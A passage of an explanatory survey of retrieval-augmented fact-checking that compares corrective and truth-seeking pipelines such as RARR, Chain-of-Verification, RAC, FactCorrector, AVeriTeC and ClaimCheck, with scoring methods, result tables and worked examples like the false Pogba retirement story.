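# Corrective and truth-seeking retrieval-augmented generation: how retrieved evidence changes the verdicts of language models on factual claims

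## What happens when a language model looks up a claim?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search fetches documents and adds them to a language model's input, and the model uses them to answer. One use of RAG is automated fact-checking, in which the model receives a claim (a statement about the world that can be true or false) and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". In *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) reviewed 199 papers on the subject. They attribute interest in it to false claims circulating online in greater numbers and more languages than professional fact-checkers can handle. They also note that developers mostly intend these systems to support a human checker's decision rather than make the final judgement.

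In a corrective pipeline, the model drafts an answer, and the system then searches for evidence and revises the draft. In a truth-seeking pipeline, the system searches for evidence first and bases its verdict on what it finds. Both pipelines use a search because the way a model is trained makes its verdicts unreliable without one.

### What a model can answer from memory

Training adjusts a language model's parameters until its output follows the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. The model can then answer many factual questions, but it has no stored list of facts with their sources. An answer that comes from the parameters alone, with no documents in the input, is called a closed-book answer.

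Closed-book answers fail most predictably on facts that the training text rarely mentions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so its accuracy depends on how often each date appears in the training text. The paper derives a lower bound on the error rate: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so optimising for those scores produces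 a model that guesses.

The other weakness is that training text stops at some date, the model's knowledge cutoff. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured how sharply performance falls after that date by asking six models about dated news events without giving them any documents. On 1,825 questions about events between January 2020 and April 2024, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with a reported cutoff of September 2024, answered 1,422 correctly (78%), while DeepSeek-V3 answered 749 (41%). On 1,802 questions tied to events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models, accuracy was between 1.3% and 10.0%. Some of the correct answers were to questions about older background, such as which office the politician Justin Fairfax held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022. Newer models have later cutoffs, but no model's parameters cover a claim that started circulating last week.

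### The parts of a RAG system

RAG changes a model's input without changing its parameters. It begins with a query, the text sent to the search. The query can be the user's own wording or a model's rewrite of it. For instance, in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT turn questions into keywords like those people type into a search engine.

A retriever then compares the query with a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or the open web, and returns the ones that match best. The match score usually measures similarity of topic and meaning, and it does not measure whether the text is true. *FVA-RAG* (2025) points out that if the query contains a false premise, the retriever may therefore rank text that shares the premise above text that examines it.

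Web pages are long and mostly irrelevant to the claim, so the system next splits them into short passages, scores each for relevance and keeps the best few. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues collected the top ten Google results for each claim and, in their main experiments, gave the model five paragraphs.

Those passages go into the prompt with the question and an instruction on how to use them, and the model writes its answer. In symbols, if *x* is the question and *C* the collection, the retriever *R* produces documents *D* = *R*(*x*, *C*), and the generator *G* produces the answer *y* = *G*(*x*, *D*). A document that the retriever misses, or that the ranking drops, cannot influence the verdict, however capable the generator is. Retrieval does not change *G*'s parameters, so whatever the model absorbed in training can still affect how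 it reads *D*.

Commercial systems often run these steps in a loop. With Anthropic's web search tool for developers, Claude decides when to search based on the prompt, receives the results, and may search several more times before giving a final answer.

### Questions, labels and scores

Most claims reach a fact-checking system as assertions, but searches work better with questions. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each claim into a yes-or-no question, which they used as the Google query. For example, the claim that Nigeria had 45 million people at independence became a question beginning "Did Nigeria have". An answer of "Yes" means the claim is true, and "No" means it is false. Other systems generate several questions per claim, one for each aspect that needs checking, which helps when a claim is partly true.

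The choice of labels determines what a system can conclude. AVeriTeC, a widely used collection of 4,568 real claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations, has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Ge and colleagues kept only the claims with a clear true or false label, which makes scoring simple but gives no credit for declining to call a claim true or false. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact uses a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict PolitiFact's exact rating. A model can fail that test by one step and still be roughly right about the claim, so results on a six-label scale are not comparable with results on a yes/no question.

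Scores can also be misread. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the label "Yes", precision is the share of the system's "Yes" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the true "Yes" claims that the system finds.

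Accuracy and macro-F1 can rank methods in opposite orders. One part of Ge and colleagues' dataset has 125 claims with the answer "Yes" and 486 with the answer "No". They ran Meta's LLaMA-3.1 on it in several ways, including direct answering, where the model reads all the passages at once, and majority vote, where it answers from each passage separately and the most common answer is chosen. The counts in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and macro-F1. The last row is a hypothetical system that reads nothing.

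| Method | True claims judged correctly (of 125) | False claims judged correctly (of 486) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 98 | 338 | 71.4% | 66.1 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 486 | 79.9% | 46.0 |
| Always "No" | 0 | 486 | 79.5% | 44.3 |

Majority vote scores more than eight points higher on accuracy by answering "No" to nearly every claim. It rejects 123 of 125 true claims, so it would be nearly worthless as a fact-checker. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the proportions of the labels. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's evaluation methods, gives the same warning about classification scores on unbalanced data. It adds that such scores ignore the quality of the reasoning, so a correct verdict reached for a bad reason gets full marks.

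### One claim in two orders

Ge and colleagues illustrate their work with the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football in response to President Emmanuel Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The false story appeared in October 2020. According to Al Arabiya's *Pogba denies UK tabloid report about quitting France team over Macron comments* (2020), the British newspaper The Sun said it had picked up the story after a sports website published it, and that the Mirror, Mail Online and others had also run it. The Sun later updated its article and apologised. Pogba had 72 caps for France at the time and went on to reach 91.

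A Google search on the claim returned documents on both sides. An article from Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet, supports it with a headline announcing that Pogba had quit. In the BBC news report *Paul Pogba*, which refutes the claim, the player calls the stories "total fake" and announces legal action against those who published them.

When a user asks a corrective pipeline whether Pogba quit, the model first drafts an answer from memory. Its training text may well contain both the false reports and the denial, so the draft could be right or wrong. If the draft is "Yes, he quit in October 2020 over Macron's remarks," the system breaks it into short statements (he quit, it was in October 2020, the remarks were the reason) and searches for evidence on each. If the search returns the BBC report, the system has grounds to revise the draft to "No, he denied it." If it returns only the Mehr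 article, the draft appears to have passed its check, and the user receives a false answer with a source attached.

A truth-seeking pipeline searches with the question "Did Paul Pogba quit international football over Macron's remarks?" before the model writes anything. The ranking step selects passages from the Mehr article and the BBC report, and the model has to decide between them. It can reach the right verdict because the BBC report carries a first-hand denial, while the Mehr article repeats what others had reported. Counting documents would be less reliable, because several outlets had repeated the story and copies of one report are not independent evidence.

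The draft shapes the search, since queries built from "he quit" and queries built from "he denied it" will tend to return different pages. It also records what the model would have answered without help. A wrong draft can do harm if a weak search fails to correct it, but a draft can also prevent errors. If the draft is "No" and the search finds only the Mehr article, a corrective system has at least some reason to doubt the claim, while a truth-seeking system that relied wholly on its documents would call it supported. The order of the steps alone therefore doesn't determine which design is safer. That probably depends on how often the model's memory is right and how often the search is.

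### Names that mislead

Neither label has a fixed meaning in the literature, and the best-known use of "corrective" refers to correcting search results. Corrective RAG (CRAG), the method of Yan and colleagues, grades the retrieved documents and replaces or supplements poor ones before the model drafts an answer. Its three grades, "Correct", "Incorrect" and "Ambiguous", describe the quality of the retrieval, not whether a claim is true. *FVA-RAG* groups CRAG with systems that use "self-critique or post-hoc correction", which fits CRAG poorly because it suggests repair after the answer. CRAG belongs with the systems that search first, since it makes its corrections before the model answers.

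"Truth-seeking" is also ambiguous. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) uses it for a type of prompt. In its experiments, a model gets the same question and documents with one of two instructions: answer according to the documents (STRICT mode), or treat them as possibly misleading and prefer the factually correct answer (TRUTH mode). The paper's method for steering the model's output starts with a weight of 0.9 on the documents in STRICT mode and 0.3 in TRUTH mode. Truth-seeking in this sense means relying more on the model's memory, whereas a truth-seeking pipeline relies on the evidence it has collected, so results about one do not carry over to the other.

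The two pipelines are best distinguished by whether an answer exists before the evidence arrives, but many real systems do not fit neatly into either category. *FVA-RAG* drafts an answer, as a corrective system does, but then treats the draft as a hypothesis and searches specifically for evidence against it. A correction step can also follow an answer that already drew on documents. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes a move from single-pass checking to multi-step workflows in which separate agents analyse the claim, retrieve evidence, verify it and explain the result. One of the prompts that Lai and Huang tested combines the two approaches by having the model settle on its own answer before comparing it with the passage.

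## How does a system correct an answer it has already drafted?

A corrective pipeline checks its draft by splitting it into atomic facts (short statements that each contain one piece of information) or by writing verification questions about it. The pipeline then judges the evidence on each fact or question and rewrites the parts of the draft that the evidence contradicts.

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) show their model how to correct a draft using an example about breathing. The draft says that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The model writes several questions about the draft, including how often the nostrils switch, and a search finds an article that puts the interval at about two hours. The model notes the disagreement and changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours", leaving the rest of the draft unchanged.

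Some systems search with questions about the draft, and others with the user's original question. Some make small edits, while others write a largely new answer. These choices affect which errors a system fixes and how much of the draft it makes worse.

### The early systems: RARR and Chain-of-Verification

RARR, from October 2022, retrieves five web pages through Google for each question about the draft and keeps the most relevant four-sentence snippet. It then prompts the model to judge whether the snippet and the draft imply the same answer, and uses a second prompt to edit the draft only if they disagree. It rejects very large edits.

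RARR aims for attribution, meaning that a reader can trace each sentence to a source. When it revised answers that Google's PaLM model had written to factual questions, human raters found that the share of fully attributed sentences rose from 35.4% to 43.4% and that 90% of the revisions kept the original intent. More than half of the sentences were still not fully attributed, partly because RARR tends to keep statements for which it finds no evidence. Gao and colleagues mostly avoid the term "fact-checking" because a sentence can match its source and still be false.

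*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, September 2023) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes verification questions about it, answers them from memory without searching, and revises the draft. This can work because models often do better on single questions than on long answers. In lists such as politicians born in a given city, only about 17% of the names given by Meta's Llama 65B were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. The best versions hide the draft from the model while it answers these questions, because a model that can see its own error tends to repeat it.

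On short biographies, the share of atomic facts that an automatic checker found supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. These figures imply that unsupported facts per biography fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 and supported ones from about 9.3 to 8.8, so the gain came from removing errors rather than adding knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that, without outside evidence, the method may let the model confirm its own wrong answer.

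### RAC: one search for the whole answer

RARR's separate search for every question makes it slow. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *RAC*, proposed Retrieval Augmented Correction, which searches once. Let *X* be the user's question, *M* the draft and *R′* the retrieved documents after ranking and shortening. The system first extracts the atomic facts:

*S* = Extract(*M*) = {*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ}

It then passes every fact through a correction prompt together with the documents and the question, and uses the corrected set *C* to revise the draft into the output *O*:

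*C* = {Correct(*s*₁, *R′*, *X*), …, Correct(*s*ₙ, *R′*, *X*)}

*O* = Revise(*X*, *M*, *C*)

The search uses *X* and not *M*, so an error in the draft cannot distort the query.

If the draft itself came from RAG, most of its statements are already right, and RAC adds a verification step. The model labels each fact True, False or Not Mentioned according to the documents, which gives the sets *S*ₜ, *S*_f and *S*ₙₘ. Only the false ones go to correction:

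*C* = *S*ₜ ∪ {Correct(*s*, *R′*, *X*) : *s* ∈ *S*_f} ∪ *S*ₙₘ

Facts that the documents do not mention stay in the answer. Li and Flanigan also tried deleting these facts, but early tests gave worse results.

The table gives results for biographies, scored by the percentage of atomic facts that the person's Wikipedia article supports. In four of the eight corrected results, GPT-3.5-Turbo made the corrections for a smaller model.

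| Model that wrote the draft | Draft from memory | After RAC | Draft with RAG | After RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |

RAC improves drafts written from memory by 9 to 32 points, but it adds at most about one point to drafts that already used documents. Every model also did better when it received the documents before writing than when its memory draft was corrected afterwards. This gap remained when Li and Flanigan supplied better documents, the dataset's own references. GPT-3.5-Turbo's corrected memory drafts scored 88.4, while answers written from those documents scored 97.6. The gap probably remains because drafts from memory contain details that the documents neither confirm nor replace.

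Correction also takes time. RAC took 3.9 times as long as generating an uncorrected RAG answer, and RARR took 70 times as long. EVER, which runs several searches for each sentence, took 150 times as long but scored 93.3 on drafts that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from memory, five points above RAC.

Whether it helps to verify statements before correcting them depends on the draft. When Llama 2 corrected every statement in its own RAG answers, the score fell from 90.2 to 81.4, but with verification first it rose slightly to 90.7. On drafts written from memory, correcting every statement raised the score from 48.7 to 79.8, while verifying first raised it only to 50.4 because the model accepted many statements that needed correcting. Checking first also lowered edit quality in *Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which corrected single claims. In all four comparisons with the same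 retriever, the version that corrected only the claims it had judged false scored lower than the one that processed every claim.

### FactCorrector: weighing the evidence in a graph

Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, use a more elaborate way of judging the draft. Their system links facts and documents in a graph and calculates how probable each fact is. It works as follows:

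1. A model splits the draft into atomic facts and replaces pronouns and incomplete names, so that each fact makes sense on its own.
2. For each fact, a model writes a Google query. The system takes the top three results, with up to 4,000 characters of text from each page.
3. A model compares the facts with the documents, and the documents with one another. It labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or neutral, and attaches a probability to the label.
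4. The system combines these links into a probability for each fact. Above 0.5 it labels the fact True, below 0.5 False, and at exactly 0.5 Unverified.
5. A correcting model receives the draft, the false and unverified facts, and the documents linked to each false fact. The prompt tells it to use only this material and not its own knowledge, and to remove unverified facts that the documents cannot settle.
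6. The system scores the new version and keeps it only if its factual precision (the share of facts with support) has risen. It repeats the process until precision reaches a set target or stops improving.

The calculation in step 4 considers every combination of true and false for all facts and documents. The probability of a combination **x** is

*P*(**x**) = (1/*Z*) ∏ⱼ *f*ⱼ(**x**)

where each factor *f*ⱼ stands for a starting belief or a link, and *Z* scales the total to 1. A fact's probability is the sum over all combinations in which it is true. Facts start at 0.5, and documents from reliable sources start at a high value such as 0.99.

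Take the claim that Paul Pogba quit international football, with invented numbers. Suppose the BBC report contradicts the claim and the Mehr article supports it. Each link has a probability of 0.9, so it gives weight 0.9 to combinations that respect it and 0.1 to those that do not. The link between the two articles is ignored. If both articles start with a 0.99 probability of being true, their effects cancel out and the claim stays at exactly 0.5, so the system labels it Unverified. If the Mehr article starts at 0.6 instead, the claim falls to about 0.20 and the system labels it False. In this example, the verdict depends entirely on how much the system trusts each source before reading it.

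FactCorrector takes a lot of computation because it compares facts with documents. For a draft with ten facts, it can retrieve 30 different documents and make up to 300 comparisons in each round.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions from VELI5, a dataset they built from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Precision rose from 0.78 to 0.97 with Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.70 to 0.93 with Mixtral 8x22B. One reason to discount these gains is that the program that measured precision also guides the corrections, and it ran on the same language model. Another is that adding true statements raises precision even if no errors are fixed, and Mixtral's corrections contained 15 facts on average, against 8 in the originals. For example, an answer with seven right facts out of ten would go from 70% to 85% by gaining ten true statements.

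A simple baseline, in which the models were told to correct the answers from memory without any search, did almost as well, with precision of 0.95 for Llama and 0.91 for Mixtral. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen similar Reddit content in training.

### What human annotators found

A human evaluation of FactCorrector shows more clearly what happens to individual facts. It covered 30 question-answer pairs from VELI5, averaging 2.3 wrong and 4.4 right facts per answer, or roughly 69 wrong and 132 right facts in total. Half of the answers in VELI5 are popular Reddit replies, and a model wrote the other half to be deliberately false. One of the model's answers says that Bitcoin's creator stayed anonymous by using his real name. Such blatant errors are probably easier to correct than the ones a model makes by accident.

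| Wrong facts in the draft | Share | Right facts in the draft | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 67.4% | Preserved | 60.9% |
| Undercorrected | 26.4% | Partially preserved | 9.2% |
| Overcorrected | 3.3% | Not preserved | 27.7% |
| Invalid | 2.9% | Invalid | 2.3% |

"Undercorrected" includes errors that the system left unchanged and errors that it replaced with another error. "Not preserved" is harder to interpret, because the annotators judged whether the content of a correct fact survived in the correction but had no separate labels for facts that disappeared and facts that became false. The published figures therefore do not show how much of the 27.7% is lost information and how much is new error. Omission is probably more common, because the prompt forbids copying the original answer and lists only the facts that need attention.

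The percentages are averages over the 30 answers, and results varied widely between answers. Based on the reported spread, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 82% for the share of wrong facts corrected and about 48% to 74% for the share of right facts preserved.

The final answer depends heavily on whether facts are lost or falsified. The table below applies the annotators' rates, rounded to whole facts, to an invented answer about Marie Curie with seven correct facts and three wrong ones.

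| Fact in the draft | Status before | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | Right | Preserved |
| Her birth year was 1867 | Right | Preserved |
| She studied in Paris | Right | Preserved |
| She married Pierre Curie | Right | Preserved |
| She and Pierre discovered polonium | Right | Partially preserved: "discovered an element" |
| She and Pierre discovered radium | Right | Not preserved |
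| She was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize | Right | Not preserved |
| She won three Nobel Prizes | Wrong | Corrected: two |
| She died in 1944 | Wrong | Corrected: 1934 |
| Her second Nobel Prize was in physics | Wrong | Undercorrected: still physics (it was chemistry) |

If the two facts marked "not preserved" are missing from the new answer, it has eight facts, of which seven are right if the partial one counts. Its precision has risen from 70% to 88%, although it has no more right facts than the draft. If the two facts have instead become false, the new answer has seven right and three wrong, the same as the draft, because the system has repaired two errors and introduced two others. Any new statements in the rewrite would change these totals.

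### Errors that the check does not reach

An error in the draft can make the search return irrelevant text. Santra and colleagues cite the false claim "One Dance was by a Mexican". A retriever that matches keywords used the wrong word, "Mexican", as a search term and returned a text about the Mexican Hat Dance, while better retrievers found the song by the Canadian rapper Drake.

Searching with a false statement can return text that agrees with it. Gao and colleagues tested a draft that said California produces the most peaches in the United States. A search using the draft's sentence returned an article that repeated the claim. A search using the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that said South Carolina had overtaken California. The wording of questions matters even without a search. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that open verification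 questions worked better than yes/no questions, and in some examples ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained.

Neutral questions do not prevent omissions, because the system asks only about what the draft mentions. Suppose a draft about Pogba reads: "In October 2020, several outlets reported that Pogba had quit the French team over Macron's remarks." Every atomic fact is true, so a corrective pipeline would have nothing to correct. But a reader who never learns of Pogba's denial will wrongly believe that he quit. Li and Flanigan found a milder form of this problem when they reviewed examples by hand. RAC had removed all the errors from a draft the model had written from memory, but information was still missing. Precision scores do not reflect such omissions because they count only the facts an answer contains.

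*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts an answer from memory and returns it at once if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it searches trusted sources and then the open web, discards irrelevant documents, and writes a new answer instead of editing the draft. It then splits the new answer into atomic facts and checks them against the documents. If neither search produces an answer that passes, the system apologises and gives none. A false premise in the user's question can still survive this process.

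One test question referred to Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, when he had won only one. The system found reports of his 2022 victory and confirmed the second title. It did not check whether the question itself made sense. Haque and colleagues call this error "False-Premise Overclaiming" and propose checking the question before any search.

In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on 650 questions, a second model compared the system's answers with those Llama gave from memory. The system's answer lost in 65 cases, and false-premise overclaiming played a part in about 14 of them. The true number of overclaiming cases may be higher, because the count covers only losses, and the comparison could end in a tie if both answers accepted the false premise.

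Even when a system recognises an error, it may not repair it properly. Given the claim that LinkedIn is based in Spain, Santra and colleagues' system answered that it is not, without naming the United States. In another case, it chose the false "The Giver is a TV show" over the correct "The Giver is a film" because its scoring favours similarity to the original claim. A system can also correct a premise without correcting the conclusion that depends on it. In one of RARR's drafts, Homer Simpson was said to have five fingers on a hand and so to need only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the five fingers to four but left the conclusion as it was.

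### Damage to sound statements

A system can also introduce an error into a correct draft when it retrieves a document that only looks relevant. RARR started with a draft that correctly said the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. Its search returned an accurate page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. RARR then replaced NBC with MeTV, even though the page did not contradict the draft.

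Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured this risk with 100 true claims, each paired with one supporting document and one containing misinformation. The correct response was to preserve each claim's meaning. According to a model acting as judge, FactCorrector did this for 87 claims with Mixtral, 78 with IBM's Granite 4.0 small, 66 with gpt-oss-120b and 60 with Llama 3.3. RAC did better with two of these four models, tied with one and did worse with one. The judge also objected when a correction added or left out important information, so not every change was a new falsehood. Still, these rates of change are high for claims that needed no correction.

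The style of rewriting matters too. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to correct 819 news summaries with RARR and with a version of Chain-of-Verification that could search. The summaries came from a dataset in which some summaries contain deliberately inserted errors. RARR's prompt contained six worked examples, while the Chain-of-Verification prompt contained none.

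One summary reported the arrest of Ozy Media's founder on fraud charges but had been altered to call the struggling company "thriving". RARR restored the meaning and kept the summary to one sentence. Chain-of-Verification also fixed the error, but it expanded the summary to several sentences, which reported the arrest and then said there was no information about it. In a small survey, 25 people rated ten summaries from each system and gave RARR an average of 0.68 and Chain-of-Verification 0.54.

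Adding text snippets from a Bing search raised RARR's overall quality score from 65 to 69 but lowered its factuality score from 62 to 60. Vladika and colleagues nevertheless conclude that effective correction needs external search. Even with the original news article as evidence, factuality reached only 67, so a good part of the remaining error must come from how the model questions, judges and rewrites the draft.

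## How does a system verify a claim against documents?

A truth-seeking pipeline, which has no draft to revise, isolates the claim, breaks it into questions, searches for evidence and selects passages. It then judges whether the passages support or refute the claim, combines those judgements into a verdict and explains it. Few systems keep all of these steps separate, but each step involves a choice that can change the verdict.

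### From FEVER to AVeriTeC

FEVER, a dataset that James Thorne and colleagues published in 2018, established the usual form of the task, in which a system retrieves evidence and then labels the claim supported, refuted or "not enough information". All the evidence came from Wikipedia. People wrote the claims for the dataset and made the false ones by altering existing sentences. Evidence for or against a claim was therefore almost certain to be in the collection, which is not guaranteed for rumours that circulate in public.

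Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, used real claims instead. They started with 8,000 articles by professional fact-checkers and ended with 4,568 claims. One annotator extracted each claim from its article and added any missing context. A second wrote questions about the claim, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A third, who saw only the claim and those questions and answers, chose a verdict independently. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if the verdicts differed again, the claim was dropped. The evidence had to predate the claim, which excludes most later pages that reveal the answer.

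Even with this care, the right verdict is sometimes debatable. When new annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, their agreement with the original verdicts was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels are also unbalanced, because journalists tend to check claims they suspect are false. Of the 500 claims that researchers use for development, 61% are labeled refuted.

### The steps and their failures

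A claim has to make sense on its own before a system can search for evidence about it. "We have 21 million unemployed" doesn't specify a country or date, so a search could return accurate figures for the wrong country or date. Sometimes the missing context is the reasoning behind the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Evidence against it is hard to find without knowing the argument that manufacturers need a chemical extracted from sharks.

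The questions then determine which parts of the claim get checked. One AVeriTeC claim, from 2020, is that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators found that emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017. They also asked whether emissions rose after 2017, and found an estimated increase of 3.4% in 2018. They therefore chose the label for conflicting or selectively chosen evidence. A system that skipped the question about emissions after 2017 would probably have called the claim supported.

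Good questions also improve the search. In a check of 20 claims, Google searches with model-written questions found adequate evidence for 9, and searches with the annotators' questions found it for 16. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, repeated the check using only the claim as the query and found complete evidence for 6. But the annotators had an advantage because they wrote their questions with the fact-checking article in front of them and already knew where to find the answer.

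A search usually returns far more text than a model can read carefully. For the competition that Akhtar and colleagues describe, the organisers collected about 1,019 web addresses per claim, of which 593 yielded readable text, totalling about 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words). Many systems first select passages with a sparse retriever, which looks for words shared with the query, and then rank them with a dense retriever, which compares numerical representations of meaning. Passages can also be too short to be useful. The original AVeriTeC baseline sometimes selected a table cell containing only a date, such as "January 24th", which was useless without the rest of the table.

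Models can also reach the wrong verdict from good evidence. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) describe how their system checked the claim that face masks caused most deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic. The system found and correctly interpreted a fact-check that contradicted the claim, but then judged the claim's negation instead of the claim itself. It wrote that the evidence "supports the claim that face masks did not directly cause most deaths" and returned the verdict "supported".

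The AVeriTeC baseline labelled each question-answer pair separately, then combined the labels with a fixed rule. The verdict was "supported" if there were only supporting pairs, "refuted" if there were only refuting pairs, and "conflicting" if there were both. One misjudged pair could therefore change the verdict. The rule also handles some evidence badly, since the 2007 emissions figure bears on the claim only when compared with the 2017 figure. Newer systems mostly avoid this by giving the model all the evidence at once. Every team did so in the 2026 competition that Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*.

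A system's explanation can be false even when its verdict is right. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT to check a claim about the vitamin content of dandelion greens without searching for evidence. It correctly labelled the claim supported but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist.

### Scoring the evidence as well as the verdict

Plain accuracy would give the dandelion answer full marks. AVeriTeC gives credit for a verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. Its original score compares the system's question-answer pairs, *Ŷ*, with the annotators' pairs, *Y*:

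*u* = (1/|*Y*|) max Σ *f*(*ŷ*, *y*) *X*(*ŷ*, *y*)

Here *f* is METEOR, a measure of how similar two texts are in wording. *X* is 1 if the scoring program matches two pairs with each other and 0 otherwise. The program chooses the matching with the highest total. A correct verdict counts only if *u* is at least 0.25.

This test was too sensitive to wording. When two people annotated the same claims, their question-answer pairs scored an average of only 0.22 against each other, below the cutoff. Often they had found different evidence for the same verdict. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one cited the country's rank in Africa and the other cited litres per person.

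The 2025 competition therefore used a language model as the judge. The judge splits the annotators' evidence into atomic facts and calculates recall:

recall = (annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports) / (all of the annotators' facts)

A verdict counts only if recall is above 0.5, so a correct verdict would score nothing if the system's evidence covered only two of the four facts in the annotators' evidence. The new score correlates at about 0.4 with human ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system covered, while the old one had almost no correlation. In one case, though, evidence whose numbers contradicted the reference still received a high score because the wording was similar.

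Seven teams completed the 2025 task, using open-weight models that had to run on a single graphics processor and take no more than a minute per claim on average. The winner, CTU AIC, scored 33.2%, against 20.2% for the organisers' baseline. A correct verdict counted only if its evidence also passed a test, so the winner may have reached many correct verdicts that earned no credit. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, later ran two of the systems on AVeriTeC claims and measured the accuracy of the verdicts alone. CTU AIC got 60.6% right, while SANCTUARY, which had come third in the competition with 25.3%, got 70.9%. Which system is better therefore depends on whether the user needs evidence as well as a verdict.

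The 2026 competition moved to claims that combine text and images. A team called HUMANE won with 54.6%, and the runner-up scored 53.7%, a difference of three claims out of 352. These scores cannot be compared with those from 2025 because the organisers changed the claims, lowered the evidence threshold to 0.3 and allowed commercial models.

### ClaimCheck, a worked example

Putta and colleagues built ClaimCheck to find out how well a small, free model can do the whole job. The version they published in May 2025 uses Qwen2.5-7B, a model that can run on modest hardware, and works as follows:

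1. It searches for an existing fact-check of the claim on a list of trusted sites. If it finds a relevant one, it goes straight to the verdict.
2. Otherwise it rewrites the claim to include the date, the speaker and the source, and generates as many questions as it considers necessary.
3. It turns each question into a Google query and reads the top five pages one at a time until one of them answers the question.
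4. It discards answers and pages that it judges irrelevant to the claim.
5. A copy of the model, fine-tuned (given extra training) on AVeriTeC's training claims, writes the verdict and an explanation.

This version was right on 313 of the 500 development claims (62.6%), only eight more than a program that always answers "refuted", as the table shows.

| Method | Accuracy on AVeriTeC's development claims |
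|---|---|
| Always "refuted" (calculated from the label shares) | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o, no evidence | 53.2% |
| ClaimCheck, May 2025 | 62.6% |
| The same, without existing fact-checks | 59.8% |
| The same, with GPT-4o giving the verdict | 39.6% |
| ClaimCheck, October 2025 | 76.4% |

Unlike the constant answer, ClaimCheck can recognise true claims, so it is more useful than this comparison suggests. But its filter was a weak point, because step 4 discarded all the evidence for 28.4% of claims.

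GPT-4o did worse with ClaimCheck's evidence than with none. Putta and colleagues found that models without fine-tuning tended to answer "not enough evidence" even when they had enough. Fine-tuning largely fixed this, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 28.0% to 62.6%. It may also have taught the model how often each label occurs in AVeriTeC, which would help on that dataset but not necessarily on others.

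The October version, *ClaimCheck: Real-Time Fact-Checking with Small Language Models*, reached 76.4% with an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The system summarises the evidence, checks whether anything is missing and, if so, searches again. It also lets the model reason at length before each output, which seems to account for much of the gain. On a sample of 100 claims, accuracy was 75% with reasoning at every step and 54% with none. Putta and colleagues did not test the repeat searches separately, so it is unknown how much those searches contribute.

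### One search or several

A system with a single round of searching has to choose all its queries before it has read anything. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, let the model decide after each search whether it needs another. Let *c* be the claim, *E* the evidence so far and *k* the model's own knowledge. At each step the model produces either an answer *a* or a new query *q*:

*f*(*c*, *E*, *k*) = *a* if the model is confident, *q* if it is not

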